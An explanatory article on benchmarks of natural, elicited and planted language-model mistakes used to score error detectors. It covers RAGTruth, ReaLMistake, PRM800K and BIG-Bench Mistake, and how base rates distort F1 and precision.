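# Datasets of naturally occurring model mistakes as ground truth for error detection

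## What a natural mistake is and how a detector is scored against it

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write fluently even when they are wrong, so researchers build error detectors. An error detector is anything that reads an output and judges whether it contains a mistake, such as another model or a human reviewer. To test a detector, researchers count the mistakes it catches and misses, which they can do only on outputs whose mistakes are already known. For real outputs, people who can recognise a wrong step or a false claim must first find the mistakes, and the dataset will wrongly label as correct anything they overlook.

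Researchers can insert mistakes into outputs on purpose, so they know where the mistakes are without searching for them. They can also collect mistakes that models actually made and pay experts to label them. In both cases, the labels become the ground truth, meaning the answers that the evaluation treats as correct.

Developers train chatbots partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards answers that rate well. This works only if the raters can tell good answers from bad ones, so McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained CriticGPT to help them by writing critiques of code. Finished work is also hard for people to check. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, observe that AI systems quickly produce more code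 than people can review thoroughly. In a talk of the same title, Trębacz (2025) reported that an OpenAI model reviews every internal pull request (a proposed change to the company's code). More than 80% of developers' reactions to it were positive. But developers react to the comments the model makes, so their approval doesn't measure how many bugs it missed, which requires testing it on code whose bugs are already recorded.

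### Natural, elicited and planted errors

Much of the relevant research is called hallucination detection, where a hallucination is a fluent statement that is false or that the available evidence does not support. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how hallucination detection benchmarks differ, sorts them by provenance, meaning how the errors got into the data. Its categories are natural, semi-natural (the errors were elicited) and synthetic (the errors were planted).

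A natural mistake is one that a model made while doing a task, rather than one that someone inserted on purpose. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had six models answer everyday questions, using three retrieved passages for each question. One question was how to prepare for an ultrasound. A passage said that 3D ultrasounds work best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy and that the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. One model confused the two ranges and recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures", a mistake that is easy to miss.

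An elicited error is also a model's own mistake, but researchers set up conditions that made mistakes likely. To build the PsiloQA dataset, *When Models Lie, We Learn* (Rykov, Petrushina and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write questions from Wikipedia passages, then asked other models those questions without showing them the passages. One model answered that the American lithographer Lillian Richter was born in 1932, but the passage gives 1915. Researchers can also elicit errors by selecting existing questions. Belikova and Rykov describe HaluEval-Wild as a set of real user queries chosen because models were likely to get them wrong.

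Planted errors are introduced deliberately, either by editing a correct answer or by asking a model to write a wrong one. *HaluEval* (2023) had ChatGPT write two false answers at a time and then choose the more plausible one, so that the errors would be hard to spot. In the example that showed ChatGPT how to choose, the correct answer is U.S. Highway 60 and the false one is U.S. Highway 70. This procedure produced 30,000 samples.

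Papers sometimes use "natural" in different senses. Rykov and colleagues list PsiloQA as natural in their comparison of datasets because they used the models' answers unaltered. A year later, two of them, Belikova and Rykov, classed it as semi-natural because the models had to answer without the text they needed. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (Kamoi, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes the errors in its ReaLMistake collection as "naturally observed", though its tasks were designed so that strong models would often fail. Classifying a dataset therefore requires checking how its outputs were produced rather than relying on the abstract's description.

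Natural errors come closest to what a user would meet, but researchers have little control over their number and kind, which depend on the model and the task. Elicited errors are plentiful and genuine, but they over-represent whatever failure the chosen condition provokes. For example, a model deprived of its source will invent dates more often than it misreads them. With planted errors, researchers can balance faulty and sound cases exactly and cover rare types of fault, but a detector may pick up traces of the planting. Niu and colleagues warn that artificial hallucinations can differ substantially from natural ones, and Belikova and Rykov warn that good performance on synthetic data may not carry over. Neither warning establishes how often it fails to do so.

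### What a label can record

The simplest label marks the whole output as faulty or sound. A more detailed one adds where the mistake is, its type, and why it counts as a mistake. The RAGTruth label for the ultrasound answer includes all of these. It marks the words from "between 20 and 32 weeks" onwards, classifies them as an "evident conflict" with the source, and sets the passage's wording beside the model's to show why. RAGTruth sorts mistakes into four types, based on whether a statement conflicts with the source or has no basis in it, and whether the mistake is evident or subtle.

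*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reduces RAGTruth's marked passages to one verdict per answer because the detector it tests evaluates each answer as a whole. A verdict alone doesn't identify which words were wrong or distinguish an outright contradiction from a harmless embellishment.

Each label also depends on a standard of correctness. Belikova and Rykov distinguish faithfulness, which is agreement with a given source, from factuality, which is agreement with the world. RAGTruth uses faithfulness, the stricter standard. If a model writes that a restaurant takes credit cards and the data it received do not mention cards, the annotators mark an error even if the restaurant does take them. Niu and colleagues tag such statements when they may be true, so that users of the dataset can choose not to count them as errors. If users do count them, a detector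 that accepts the sentence because it has correct information about the restaurant is scored as missing an error.

### Recall, precision, false alarms and F1

Suppose the labels are verdicts and the detector either flags an output or lets it pass. Four counts then describe everything that happened. True positives (TP) are faulty outputs that the detector flagged, and false negatives (FN) are faulty outputs that it let pass. False positives (FP) are sound outputs that it flagged, and true negatives (TN) are sound outputs that it let pass. The usual measures follow from these counts:

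- Base rate = (TP + FN) / all outputs: the share of outputs that are faulty.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN): the share of faulty outputs that the detector flags.
- False alarm rate = FP / (FP + TN): the share of sound outputs that the detector flags.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP): the share of flagged outputs that are faulty.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or equivalently 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN).

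F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it lies closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average does. It is popular because it summarizes the result in one number, but that number is hard to compare across datasets with different base rates.

The share of outputs that contain mistakes varies widely by task and model. In RAGTruth, it runs from 27.6% for summaries of recent news to 68.6% for descriptions of businesses written from structured data. For RAGTruth's question-answering part, *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* reports 4.4% for GPT-4 and 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, a much smaller model. The share also varies with difficulty. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of worked solutions to maths problems, between 3.5% and 51.8% of the solutions that reached the right final answer contain a faulty step, depending on the problem set. In OpenAI's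 *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart based on real use, 4.8% of responses from gpt-5-thinking contain at least one major incorrect claim, compared with 20.6% for the older GPT-4o.

A single model's error rate depends on what one counts. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) measured how often five recent models name nonexistent software packages when writing code. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of the five per package mentioned (5.02%) but the lowest per output (2.15%), mainly because it refused almost a third of the prompts and refusals contain no package names.

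The share of faulty outputs can change a detector's scores. In an invented example, a detector with 60% recall and a 10% false alarm rate checks 1,000 outputs from each of two sources. In the first source, 62% of outputs are faulty, about the share among GPT-4's answers in ReaLMistake. In the second, 5% are faulty, close to OpenAI's production figure for gpt-5-thinking.

| Invented example, per 1,000 outputs | Base rate 62% | Base rate 5% |
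|---|---|---|
| Faulty outputs | 620 | 50 |
| Faulty outputs flagged (TP) | 372 | 30 |
| Faulty outputs let pass (FN) | 248 | 20 |
| Sound outputs flagged (FP) | 38 | 95 |
| Precision | 91% | 24% |
| F1 | 0.72 | 0.34 |
| F1 of a detector that flags everything | 0.77 | 0.10 |

The detector catches the same share of faulty outputs in both columns and wrongly flags the same share of sound ones. Yet nine in ten of its flags mark real faults in the first column, compared with about one in four in the second, and F1 falls by more than half. This is because the second source has 950 sound outputs, so a 10% false alarm rate produces 95 false alarms, more than three times the number of faults caught.

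With R for recall, A for the false alarm rate and b for the base rate, the appendix of *Steering LLMs?* (2026) has a form of F1 that comes to

F1 = 2R / (1 + R + A × (1 − b)/b).

The base rate b matters only through (1 − b)/b, the number of sound outputs for each faulty one. This ratio is 19 at a base rate of 5% but only about 0.6 at 62%, where false alarms have little effect.

In the last row of the table, a detector that flags every output has perfect recall and precision equal to the base rate, b, so its F1 is 2b/(1 + b). At a base rate of 62%, that is 0.77, which beats the invented detector's 0.72 even though the invented detector can sometimes tell faulty outputs from sound ones. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) proves that a detector with no information maximizes its expected F1 by flagging everything, whatever the base rate, because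 each further flag raises the expected score. Flagging at random with probability b gives precision, recall and F1 of about b, or 0.62 here. An F1 of 0.7 may therefore be a strong result on a dataset with few errors but worse than flagging everything on one with many, so it can't be interpreted without the base rate.

Lipton and colleagues also point out that F1 depends on which class counts as positive. If the invented detector's task were to pick out the sound outputs, its F1 at the 5% base rate would be 0.94 instead of 0.34, with the same decisions. So it helps to check which class a paper treats as positive.

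F1 scores from datasets with different base rates therefore cannot be compared directly. Recall and the false alarm rate are better for this because each is calculated from one class only. Siblini, Fréry and colleagues (2019) illustrate this in *Master your Metrics with Calibration* by removing a random half of the positive cases from a test set. Recall and the false alarm rate stay the same, but precision drops. They still keep precision because, where faults are rare, false alarms waste most of the reviewers' time, and precision reflects this. They recompute it for an agreed base rate b₀ by multiplying the false positives by b(1 − b₀) / (b₀(1 − b)), where b is the dataset's own base rate. For the invented detector, going from 62% to 5%, the factor is 31. The 38 false alarms count as 1,178, and precision is 372 / 1,550, or 24%, as in the right-hand column.

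The correction adjusts only for the base rate. It assumes that the detector would have the same recall and false alarm rate on the other dataset. There is often little reason to expect that, because the mistakes there may be subtler or the sound answers more confusing. Belikova and Rykov treat every score as a property of a detector and a benchmark together. They consider scores from two benchmarks directly comparable only if the benchmarks agree closely enough on what counts as an error, the unit they label, the metric and the kind of cases they contain.

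Their experiment shows how much the metric alone can matter when labels mark passages of text. They used the English part of Mu-SHROOM, a multilingual collection that keeps each annotator's markings separately, and scored one annotator's markings as if a detector had produced them, using the other annotators' markings as the reference. An F1 that counts only markings with identical boundaries was 0.29 when the reference was the text that most of the other annotators had marked, and 0.07 when it was everything that any of them had marked. With the same change of reference, Span Coverage F1, a measure they propose that counts any marking lying wholly inside a reference passage as correct, rose from 0.41 to 0.75. They show that marking a single character inside each reference passage gives a perfect Span Coverage F1, and they recommend reporting it next to a measure of how much of the text the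 two sets of markings share.

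## Expert verdicts on whole answers: the ReaLMistake collection

For the ReaLMistake collection, Kamoi and colleagues had experts judge 900 whole answers as faulty or sound. GPT-4-0613, the June 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, produced 420 of the answers, and Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta, produced the other 480. The researchers then tested how many of the faulty answers twelve language models could detect. Strong models missed most of GPT-4's mistakes on two of the collection's three tasks.

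### Tasks that people can mark and models get wrong

Many requests to a language model have no definite right answer. Careful readers disagree, for example, about which content a summary should keep, so if a reader marks a summary as faulty and a detector passes it, nobody can say which is mistaken. Earlier researchers used tasks such as sorting words and playing chess because they have definite answers, but these are far from what people usually want from a chatbot. Grade-school maths is closer to ordinary use, but strong models had become too good at it to make enough mistakes. Harder questions that need a specialist or a very long document are difficult for the annotators as well as the model.

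Planted errors would have got round the shortage, but Kamoi and colleagues ruled them out because they wanted realistic test conditions. They started from the marking instead, and chose four criteria that a person can apply with a yes or a no:

- Reasoning correctness: the steps of the argument are logically valid.
- Instruction-following: the answer meets the requirements stated in the prompt.
- Context-faithfulness: the answer agrees with the text supplied in the prompt and ignores no part of it.
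- Parameterized knowledge: the facts that the model supplies from memory are true. (The name refers to a model's parameters, the numbers that training sets.)

They then designed three tasks that an annotator can mark with these criteria alone. To make mistakes likely, they included things that models were known to do badly, such as meeting many requirements at once or noticing a small error in a text. The prompts are short, averaging between 119 and 523 tokens (words or pieces of words) depending on the task and model, and answering them requires only high-school maths and facts from Wikipedia.

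In the maths task, the model writes a word problem and its solution, following a list of requirements. The requirements come from AQuA, a collection of algebra problems with worked solutions. For each AQuA problem, GPT-4 listed properties such as the topic, a phrase in the question or an operation in the solution, and a script recorded what kinds of number appear. Two to four of these properties became the specific requirements of a prompt. The most common requirement, in 63% of prompts, restricts the kinds of number in the solution.

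In the fact-checking task, the model receives a sentence from Wikipedia and numbered lines from the web pages cited for it. It must check every piece of information in the sentence, cite the lines it relies on and use no outside knowledge. It then concludes that the sentence is supported, that it is not supported, or that the matter is unclear. The material comes from WiCE, a fact-checking dataset with a middle label for partially supported sentences. ReaLMistake merges that label into "not supported", so one unsupported detail is enough to make the whole sentence "not supported".

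In the answerability task, the model gets a factual question and must either answer it from memory or declare it unanswerable. A question is unanswerable if it contains a false statement or requires knowledge from after a date given in the prompt. The questions come from HotpotQA, a set of Wikipedia questions that each take several facts to answer. GPT-4 added a detail from a related article to a third of them, altering a number in the detail. It added a detail with some other factual mistake to another third. For the rest, the researchers set the date to a year before one mentioned in the source paragraphs. These steps don't guarantee that a question is unanswerable, so the annotators had to look up the facts.

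### One prompt and its labels

One maths prompt begins with general rules, such as that the question must have a unique answer and no needless information, and that the solution must not approximate. It then gives specific requirements. The problem must involve relative speed on a circular track and include the phrase "Marla completes 32 laps around the track per hour". The solution must involve division and rounding to the nearest whole number, and must include integers, numbers with one decimal place, numbers with two decimal places and fractions, but no other type of number.

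GPT-4 made the track 400 metres long and asked how many kilometres Marla runs in 2.5 hours. It then multiplied 32 laps by 400 metres to get 12,800 metres an hour, converted this to 12.8 kilometres an hour, and multiplied by 2.5 to get 32 kilometres.

The expert labelled the answer an instruction-following error and explained why. Marla runs alone, so the problem involves no relative speed. Nothing needs rounding, and no number in the solution has two decimal places. The arithmetic is right, though, and a teacher in a hurry might use the problem unchanged.

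Anyone can check this label by looking for the missing items, which was the aim of the design. But the prompt is less clear-cut. One rule forbids approximation while another requires rounding, and the list of number types could mean the types allowed rather than the types required. The verdict holds here on either reading of the list, because relative speed is missing.

Llama 2 70B did much worse on the same prompt. It gave the track a diameter of 800 metres, asked how many minutes one lap takes, used the diameter as the distance run in an hour, and converted 0.8 kilometres an hour into 800 metres a second. Its answer was about one minute, but at 32 laps an hour a lap takes 60/32, or 1.875, minutes. The expert noted the missing relative speed, the unnecessary track length and the faulty speed calculation, but not that Llama 2 wrote "She completes" where the required phrase has "Marla completes".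 An expert explanation is therefore enough to justify the verdict, but it isn't a full list of the faults. That would matter to anyone who used the explanations to score a critic, a detector that describes the mistakes it finds.

### How the experts marked the answers

The annotators were 14 faculty members and graduate students. They worked from nine pages of instructions and practised on five difficult cases per task. The researchers gave them feedback and assigned five more cases to anyone who made major mistakes. Training everyone took about two weeks. One annotator then labelled each answer and another verified the label. The researchers removed answers marked "not sure", along with any whose only faults lay outside the four criteria. They removed only 3.8% of cases, and they regard this low share as evidence that the tasks are objective.

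A person who verifies an existing label may simply agree with it. Kamoi and colleagues therefore had three experts mark samples of 35 answers for each combination of task and model without seeing the existing labels, then scored their judgments against those labels. The average F1 was 95.7, with 99.4 on Llama 2's answers and 92.0 on GPT-4's, so GPT-4's mistakes are harder for people to detect too.

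F1 also overstates agreement when most answers are faulty. On GPT-4's answers, the experts' verdicts matched the labels 94% of the time for fact-checking and 88% of the time for the other two tasks, where they differed on about one answer in eight. Labels of this quality can show a large gap between people and detectors, but they are not reliable enough to rank two detectors that score a few points apart.

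The agreement figures cover verdicts only, and the published examples suggest that the categories and explanations are less reliable. One fact-checking prompt contains the claim that the rugby player Mick Adams was born in Widnes, Lancashire, and died aged 65 in Tamworth, New South Wales. The evidence is a BBC report of his death, which calls him a former Widnes captain but doesn't give his birthplace. GPT-4's answer treated the report as confirming his birth in Widnes, didn't check his age, and called the matter unclear when the rules required "not supported". The expert caught all three faults but classified them as instruction-following and reasoning errors, although the annotators' instructions class misread evidence and unchecked details as failures of context-faithfulness. The expert's note on Llama 2's answer to the same prompt mentions an "Eric", but nobody of that name appears in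 the printed example.

### What the twelve detectors scored

Each detector received the original prompt and the answer, and was told to mark the answer as containing an error if it broke any instruction or requirement in the prompt. It had to explain its reasoning, then give a verdict in fixed wording. The researchers wrote four versions of the detectors' instructions, none with worked examples, used the same four for all three tasks, and averaged the scores.

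GPT-4-0125, the January 2024 version of GPT-4, caught 59.5% of GPT-4-0613's faulty answers in the maths task, 11.9% in fact-checking and 12.6% in answerability. When it flagged an answer, it was usually right, with precision between 88% and 95%. The experts caught 81.8%, 95.5% and 86.4% on the same three tasks. The expert figures are consistent with 18, 21 and 19 out of 22 faulty answers, so one answer more or less would change them by almost five points, but the gaps in fact-checking and answerability are far larger than that.

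By F1, however, Llama 2 70B was far better than GPT-4-0125 on those two tasks, with 69.9 against 20.8 in fact-checking and 69.8 against 22.1 in answerability. The false alarm rate explains this. Kamoi and colleagues report accuracy instead, but accuracy, recall (R) and the base rate (b) together determine the false alarm rate (A):

A = 1 − (accuracy − b × R) / (1 − b).

In fact-checking, Llama 2 70B had an accuracy of 0.582 and a recall of 0.832, and the base rate of errors was 0.629. These figures imply that it flagged 83% of the faulty answers and about 84% of the sound ones (its false alarm rate), so its verdicts carried no information about which answers were faulty. Its precision of 62.4% is about the same as the base rate. The false alarm rates of the other detectors in the table were calculated the same way. They may be slightly too high for weak detectors, because a reply without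 a readable verdict presumably counts as inaccurate.

| Detector on GPT-4-0613's answers (recall / false alarm rate / F1, in %) | Maths | Fact-checking | Answerability |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-0125 | 59.5 / 13 / 70.9 | 11.9 / 1 / 20.8 | 12.6 / 3 / 22.1 |
| GPT-4-0613, on its own answers | 48.0 / 5 / 63.1 | 6.8 / 0 / 12.7 | 11.5 / 5 / 20.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 35.9 / 5 / 50.1 | 38.6 / 20 / 48.9 | 26.4 / 15 / 38.5 |
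| Llama 2 70B | 75.3 / 70 / 59.5 | 83.2 / 84 / 69.9 | 79.3 / 73 / 69.8 |
| Flagging every answer | 100 / 100 / 76.7 | 100 / 100 / 77.2 | 100 / 100 / 76.7 |

In fact-checking, GPT-4-0125 flagged faulty answers about eight times as often as sound ones, so it could distinguish them, but it flagged very few answers overall. Its F1 score is low because it flagged so rarely, while Llama 2's is inflated by indiscriminate flagging.

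Kamoi and colleagues compare each detector's F1 score with that of a baseline that flags answers at random, as often as errors occur. Most of their detectors score below it. Flagging every answer is a harder baseline to beat, and only one of the 72 F1 scores (twelve detectors, three tasks and two sets of answers) is above it. GPT-4-0125 scores 90.8 on Llama 2's maths answers, where flagging every answer scores 88.9.

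Stronger models tended to flag fewer answers as wrong. The researchers measured strength by Elo ratings from the LMSYS Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. On GPT-4's answers, precision rose with the rating in all three tasks (correlations of 0.64 to 0.77). Recall fell with the rating in fact-checking and answerability (−0.66 and −0.67) but showed no trend in maths (0.12). On Llama 2's answers, the decline in recall was weaker and not statistically significant, and in maths recall rose with the rating (0.67). The often-missed errors are therefore mainly GPT-4's in fact-checking and answerability, based on results from twelve detectors.

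The GPT-4 detectors' results depended heavily on which model wrote the answers. GPT-4-0125 caught 86.9% of Llama 2's faulty answers in maths and 59.5% of GPT-4-0613's. The figures were 54.8% and 11.9% in fact-checking, and 62.1% and 12.6% in answerability. One explanation is that Llama 2's mistakes are cruder, as the lap problem and the experts' near-perfect scores suggest. But Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus caught more of GPT-4's faulty answers than of Llama 2's on two tasks, with 38.6% against 32.6% in fact-checking and 26.4% against 13.3% in answerability. If crudeness were the only cause, Claude should have found Llama 2's mistakes easier too.

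Shared blind spots may therefore be part of the explanation. When a later version of GPT-4 checks answers that GPT-4 got wrong, it is likely to go wrong on many of them again. The experiment wasn't designed to separate the two explanations, since the two sets of answers differ in many ways.

The comparison with people also needs some care, because annotators of the answerability task were told to check every statement against Wikipedia or another reliable source, whereas the detectors worked from memory. Part of the gap on that task therefore comes from access to reference works. A model that doesn't know which planet a crater is on can't find out by reading the answer more closely. In fact-checking, though, the prompt contains everything a detector needs, and GPT-4-0125's recall was lowest there. The experts had also learned how strictly to mark during two weeks of practice. The researchers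 did not collect confidence scores, which would have shown whether GPT-4-0125 could have caught more flawed answers at a lower threshold.

### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

One question in the answerability task asks in which era the Norwegian composer who gave his name to the Grieg crater on Mars worked. The crater is on Mercury, so the model should have called the question unanswerable. GPT-4 replied that Edvard Grieg belonged to the Romantic era. GPT-4-0125, Claude 3 Opus and Qwen 1.5 72B (an open model from Alibaba) all accepted this answer and repeated that the crater is on Mars.

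Two open models, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B, flagged the answer, so both count as having detected the error, though neither explanation mentioned the planet. Mixtral's reason was that the answer didn't mention the date given in the prompt. Llama 2's was that the question uses the past tense for a future event, the composition of Grieg's music.

Kamoi and colleagues read the explanations that five detectors gave for their verdicts on 20 of GPT-4's answers from each task. GPT-4-0125 and Claude 3 Opus gave relatively good explanations, though these contained some mistakes, especially in the maths task. The other three detectors, all open models, often gave wrong reasons even when their verdicts were right. They also reported errors in answers that had none, which is why their precision was low.

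The detectors gave different verdicts and reasons on the problem about Marla's laps. GPT-4-0125 flagged the answer and noticed the missing rounding, but overlooked relative speed. Claude 3 Opus passed the answer and claimed that the final figure of 32 kilometres satisfied the rounding requirement. Llama 2 70B flagged it after miscalculating 12.8 kilometres an hour for 2.5 hours as 3.2 kilometres. The researchers labelled Llama's verdict wrong in their note, apparently by mistake, since the expert also marked the answer as an error. In the Mick Adams case, four of the five detectors flagged GPT-4's answer, but all five accepted that the BBC report confirms where he was born.

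Recall computed from whole-answer verdicts is thus an upper limit on how often a detector found the actual mistake. If an automatic filter discards every flagged answer, it doesn't matter whether a wrong answer was flagged for the right reason. But a flag raised for the wrong reason is little use to a person who has to correct the answer, and may lead them to look for a fault that isn't there.

### Prompt wording and three remedies

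The four versions of the instructions combine two wordings with two orders of the options at the end. The detector's task is to detect errors in one wording and to evaluate whether the response is valid in the other, and both define an error the same way. Averaged over all twelve detectors and the three tasks, recall was 16.9 percentage points higher with the error-detection wording. Changing the order of the options shifted recall by 16.0 points with that wording and by 27.2 points with the other.

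Kamoi and colleagues give conflicting accounts of which option order raises recall. In the main text, they report that recall rises when the "error" option comes first, but in a figure caption they report the opposite. The prompts printed in their appendix match the caption. If the caption is right, detectors prefer the option they read second, not the one they read first, as the paper concludes.

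The reactions behind these averages varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 24 points. Llama 2 70B seems to have been particularly erratic. Its average F1 on GPT-4's maths answers, 59.5, is lower than both its average precision (73.0) and its average recall (75.3), which cannot happen with a single prompt because F1 always lies between the two. Three prompts that led it to flag nearly everything and one that led it to flag almost nothing would produce roughly these figures. The prompt changes barely affected GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, so the wordings tested don't explain their low recall or offer an easy way to raise it.

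The researchers also tried three techniques that had improved language models in other kinds of work. One was self-consistency, which means asking the same model several times, with some randomness, and taking the majority verdict. They tested it on 50 of GPT-4's answers per task, with five verdicts from GPT-4-0125 on each answer. In the maths task, recall rose from 65.5% to 75.9%, or three more of the 29 faulty answers. The method caught five faulty answers instead of four in fact-checking, and three instead of four in answerability. These results suggest that self-consistency may help in maths but not in the other two tasks, though too few answers were tested to be sure.

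A majority vote among Llama 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Qwen 1.5 72B, each run with all four prompts, did worse than Llama 2 70B alone. On the answerability task, F1 fell from 69.8 to 26.8 for GPT-4's answers, and the vote caught only 0.8% of Llama 2's faulty answers. This would be expected if two of the three models judge most answers correct, because the majority then does too. The experiment doesn't show how well a vote among the stronger models would do, or a vote in which one objection is enough to flag an answer.

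The last remedy was a short checklist instructing the detector to read the prompt and the answer carefully, check each requirement and explain the result, and only then decide. Recall on GPT-4's answers changed little for GPT-4-0125, falling 4.6 points in maths and rising 2.3 in fact-checking and 4.6 in answerability. Claude 3 Opus gained 19.5 points in maths but lost 31.8 in fact-checking. Gemini 1.0 Pro lost at least 25 points in every task.

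None of the three techniques changes the detector's knowledge or training. The researchers didn't give it a search engine or train it on labelled mistakes, so their results don't rule out that either would help.

### How natural the mistakes are

The mistakes in ReaLMistake are genuine in the sense that nobody edited the answers or asked for wrong ones. GPT-4, for example, mistook Mick Adams's rugby club for his birthplace while checking the claim about him. But the tasks were chosen to elicit errors, so the error rates of about 62% for GPT-4 and 80% for Llama 2 reflect that choice more than how often a user would encounter a mistake.

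The detectors' precision also depends on those error rates. If 5% of answers contained errors, the recall and false alarm rates in the table would give GPT-4-0125 a precision of about 19% to 31%, so most of its flags would be false alarms.

The answerability task also has a planted component. GPT-4 wrote false statements into many of the questions, and annotators then judged whether the answering model had detected them. The model's failures to detect these planted errors are still genuine mistakes. People also ask questions that rest on false beliefs, but they have reasons for those beliefs, whereas GPT-4 was following instructions to add a detail and then falsify it. Some of the original questions already contained mistakes, and the published example that wrongly places a crater on Mars doesn't indicate whether GPT-4 introduced the error.

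The other tasks also vary in realism. Checking a sentence against its cited source is ordinary editorial work, but few people would ask for a maths problem whose solution has a specified number of decimal places, and many would be content with the problem about Marla. The fact-checking results are therefore the best guide to practical use. On that task, GPT-4-0125 missed 88% of the faulty answers even though it was given the evidence.

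### Scores for later models

All of the published scores come from detectors run between 28 February and 20 March 2024, and Kamoi and colleagues' conference poster lists the same twelve detectors. A search found no ReaLMistake scores for models from 2025 or 2026. The answers and labels have been public since 2024, so newer models tested now may have been trained on them.

The closest more recent evidence comes from a different task, judging feedback on code. In AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, a project at the National University of Singapore with an intern from summer 2025, 14 models judged their own and each other's feedback on 366 faulty Python programs by high-school students. They recognised more than 96% of the correct feedback but caught less than 25% of the incorrect feedback. In *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, AICET also reports that a high Elo rating did not predict good judging. GPT-4-0125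 likewise had low recall and few false alarms on ReaLMistake's fact-checking and answerability tasks, so the pattern isn't peculiar to ReaLMistake. However, a result on programming feedback can't show how newer models would do on ReaLMistake's tasks.

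## Labels for the first wrong step in short worked solutions

When each answer has only one verdict, a detector can give the correct verdict for the wrong reason, as several did on ReaLMistake. A single verdict is also little help to someone correcting a ten-line solution, because it doesn't show which line to look at.

In a worked solution, a model writes out its reasoning in steps, and researchers usually label the first wrong step. Annotators read the steps in order and stop at the first that contains a mistake. If they find none, they label the solution as sound.

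They stop there because later steps are hard to judge. One problem in *ProcessBench* asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small open model from Alibaba's Qwen family correctly subtracted 360° to get cos 208°. It then used the false identity cos θ = cos(180° − θ), whose two sides have opposite signs, to replace cos 208° with cos(−28°). In the next step it applied the true identity cos(−θ) = cos θ to get cos 28°. This step follows from the one before, but it leads towards a wrong answer (the right one is 152). Annotators could reasonably disagree about whether it is correct, so the label marks only the earlier step, where the model used the false identity.

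Labeling only the first wrong step suits short solutions, where an early mistake usually spoils the rest. It suits long reasoning less well, because models often notice a mistake and recover, as *Beyond the First Error* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) points out.

### PRM800K and the origin of step labels

Researchers first collected step labels to train models, not to test them. Uesato and colleagues gave an early definition in 2022 for grade-school maths. According to *AutoPRM* (2024), annotators look for the first step where the reasoning is incorrect or that must be revised to reach the right solution.

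Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) did this on a far larger scale at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*. They wanted to generate many solutions to a problem and pick the best one using a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a solution. The alternative was an outcome reward model, which is trained only on whether each solution's final answer is right.

The PRM800K dataset contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems. A version of GPT-4 trained to put each step on a new line wrote all the solutions. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were valid but unhelpful or slightly misleading. Labellers could see the correct final answer but not a reference solution, which might have biased them towards one method. To qualify, they had to agree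 with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 test questions.

In the second phase of the project, which produced about 95% of the labels, labellers stopped at the first negative step. Lightman and colleagues give two reasons for this. First, recording the first mistake takes little extra work, because a labeller without an answer key can show that a solution is wrong only by finding a mistake in it. Second, stopping there makes the comparison with outcome reward models fairer, because both kinds of label reveal that a faulty solution contains a mistake, and the step label adds only its location.

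The researchers selected solutions for labeling by looking for those with a wrong final answer but a high score from their current process reward model, because obvious mistakes would have taught the model little. They retrained the model between rounds and repeated the search. As a result, only 13.2% of the solutions in the second phase reached the right answer. The mistakes are GPT-4's own, but the dataset over-represents those that the reward model had missed.

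On recent science and maths exam questions, the resulting process reward model picked a solution with the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome reward model. The two models had different training sets, but process labels also gave better results in a smaller experiment that trained both kinds of model on the same solutions.

PRM800K is much less useful for testing whether a detector can locate mistakes. The faulty solutions in its main test set end at the first wrong step, so a detector could find every mistake by naming the last step. *ProcessBench* counts only 90 complete solutions in the PRM800K test data.

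### BIG-Bench Mistake: finding a mistake and repairing it

*LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues, 2023) introduces BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset for testing detectors. It contains 2,186 step-by-step answers, or traces, that Google's PaLM 2 wrote for five kinds of puzzle: sorting words, tracking objects as people swap them, logical deduction, arithmetic with several operations, and closing brackets in the right order.

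In one trace, PaLM 2 had to sort "hypochlorite", "ponderosa", "phone" and "credulity". Its fourth step drops "hypochlorite" and lists the other three words in order, but the final answer has all four in the right order. Checking only the final answer would therefore miss the mistake that the step label marks in step four.

The researchers chose these puzzles partly because PaLM 2 did badly on them, so the errors are elicited. They also wanted mistakes that anyone could recognise, and they acknowledge that the resulting tasks are artificial. For each puzzle except the brackets, at least three annotators without special expertise labelled each of 300 traces, 255 with wrong final answers and 45 with right ones, and the majority label counted. A program labelled most of the bracket traces by comparing them with correct steps.

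The annotators agreed almost perfectly. Krippendorff's alpha, on which 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement, was at least 0.979 for every puzzle. In arithmetic, however, 255 of the 300 traces have wrong answers but only 238 have a labelled mistake, so at least 17 traces with wrong answers have no labelled mistake. Some of these answers may be right but in an unexpected format, since a program accepted only exact matches. Others may be wrong because of the opening step, which contained an error copied from the prompt's examples. The researchers removed that step before labelling.

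Tyen and colleagues then asked five models to name the first wrong step or report that there was none. They gave credit only for the exact step. GPT-4 did best, scoring 52.9% overall when it gave a separate yes or no for each step and 39.8% when it read the whole trace and named a step. PaLM 2, which was checking its own work, never exceeded 25%.

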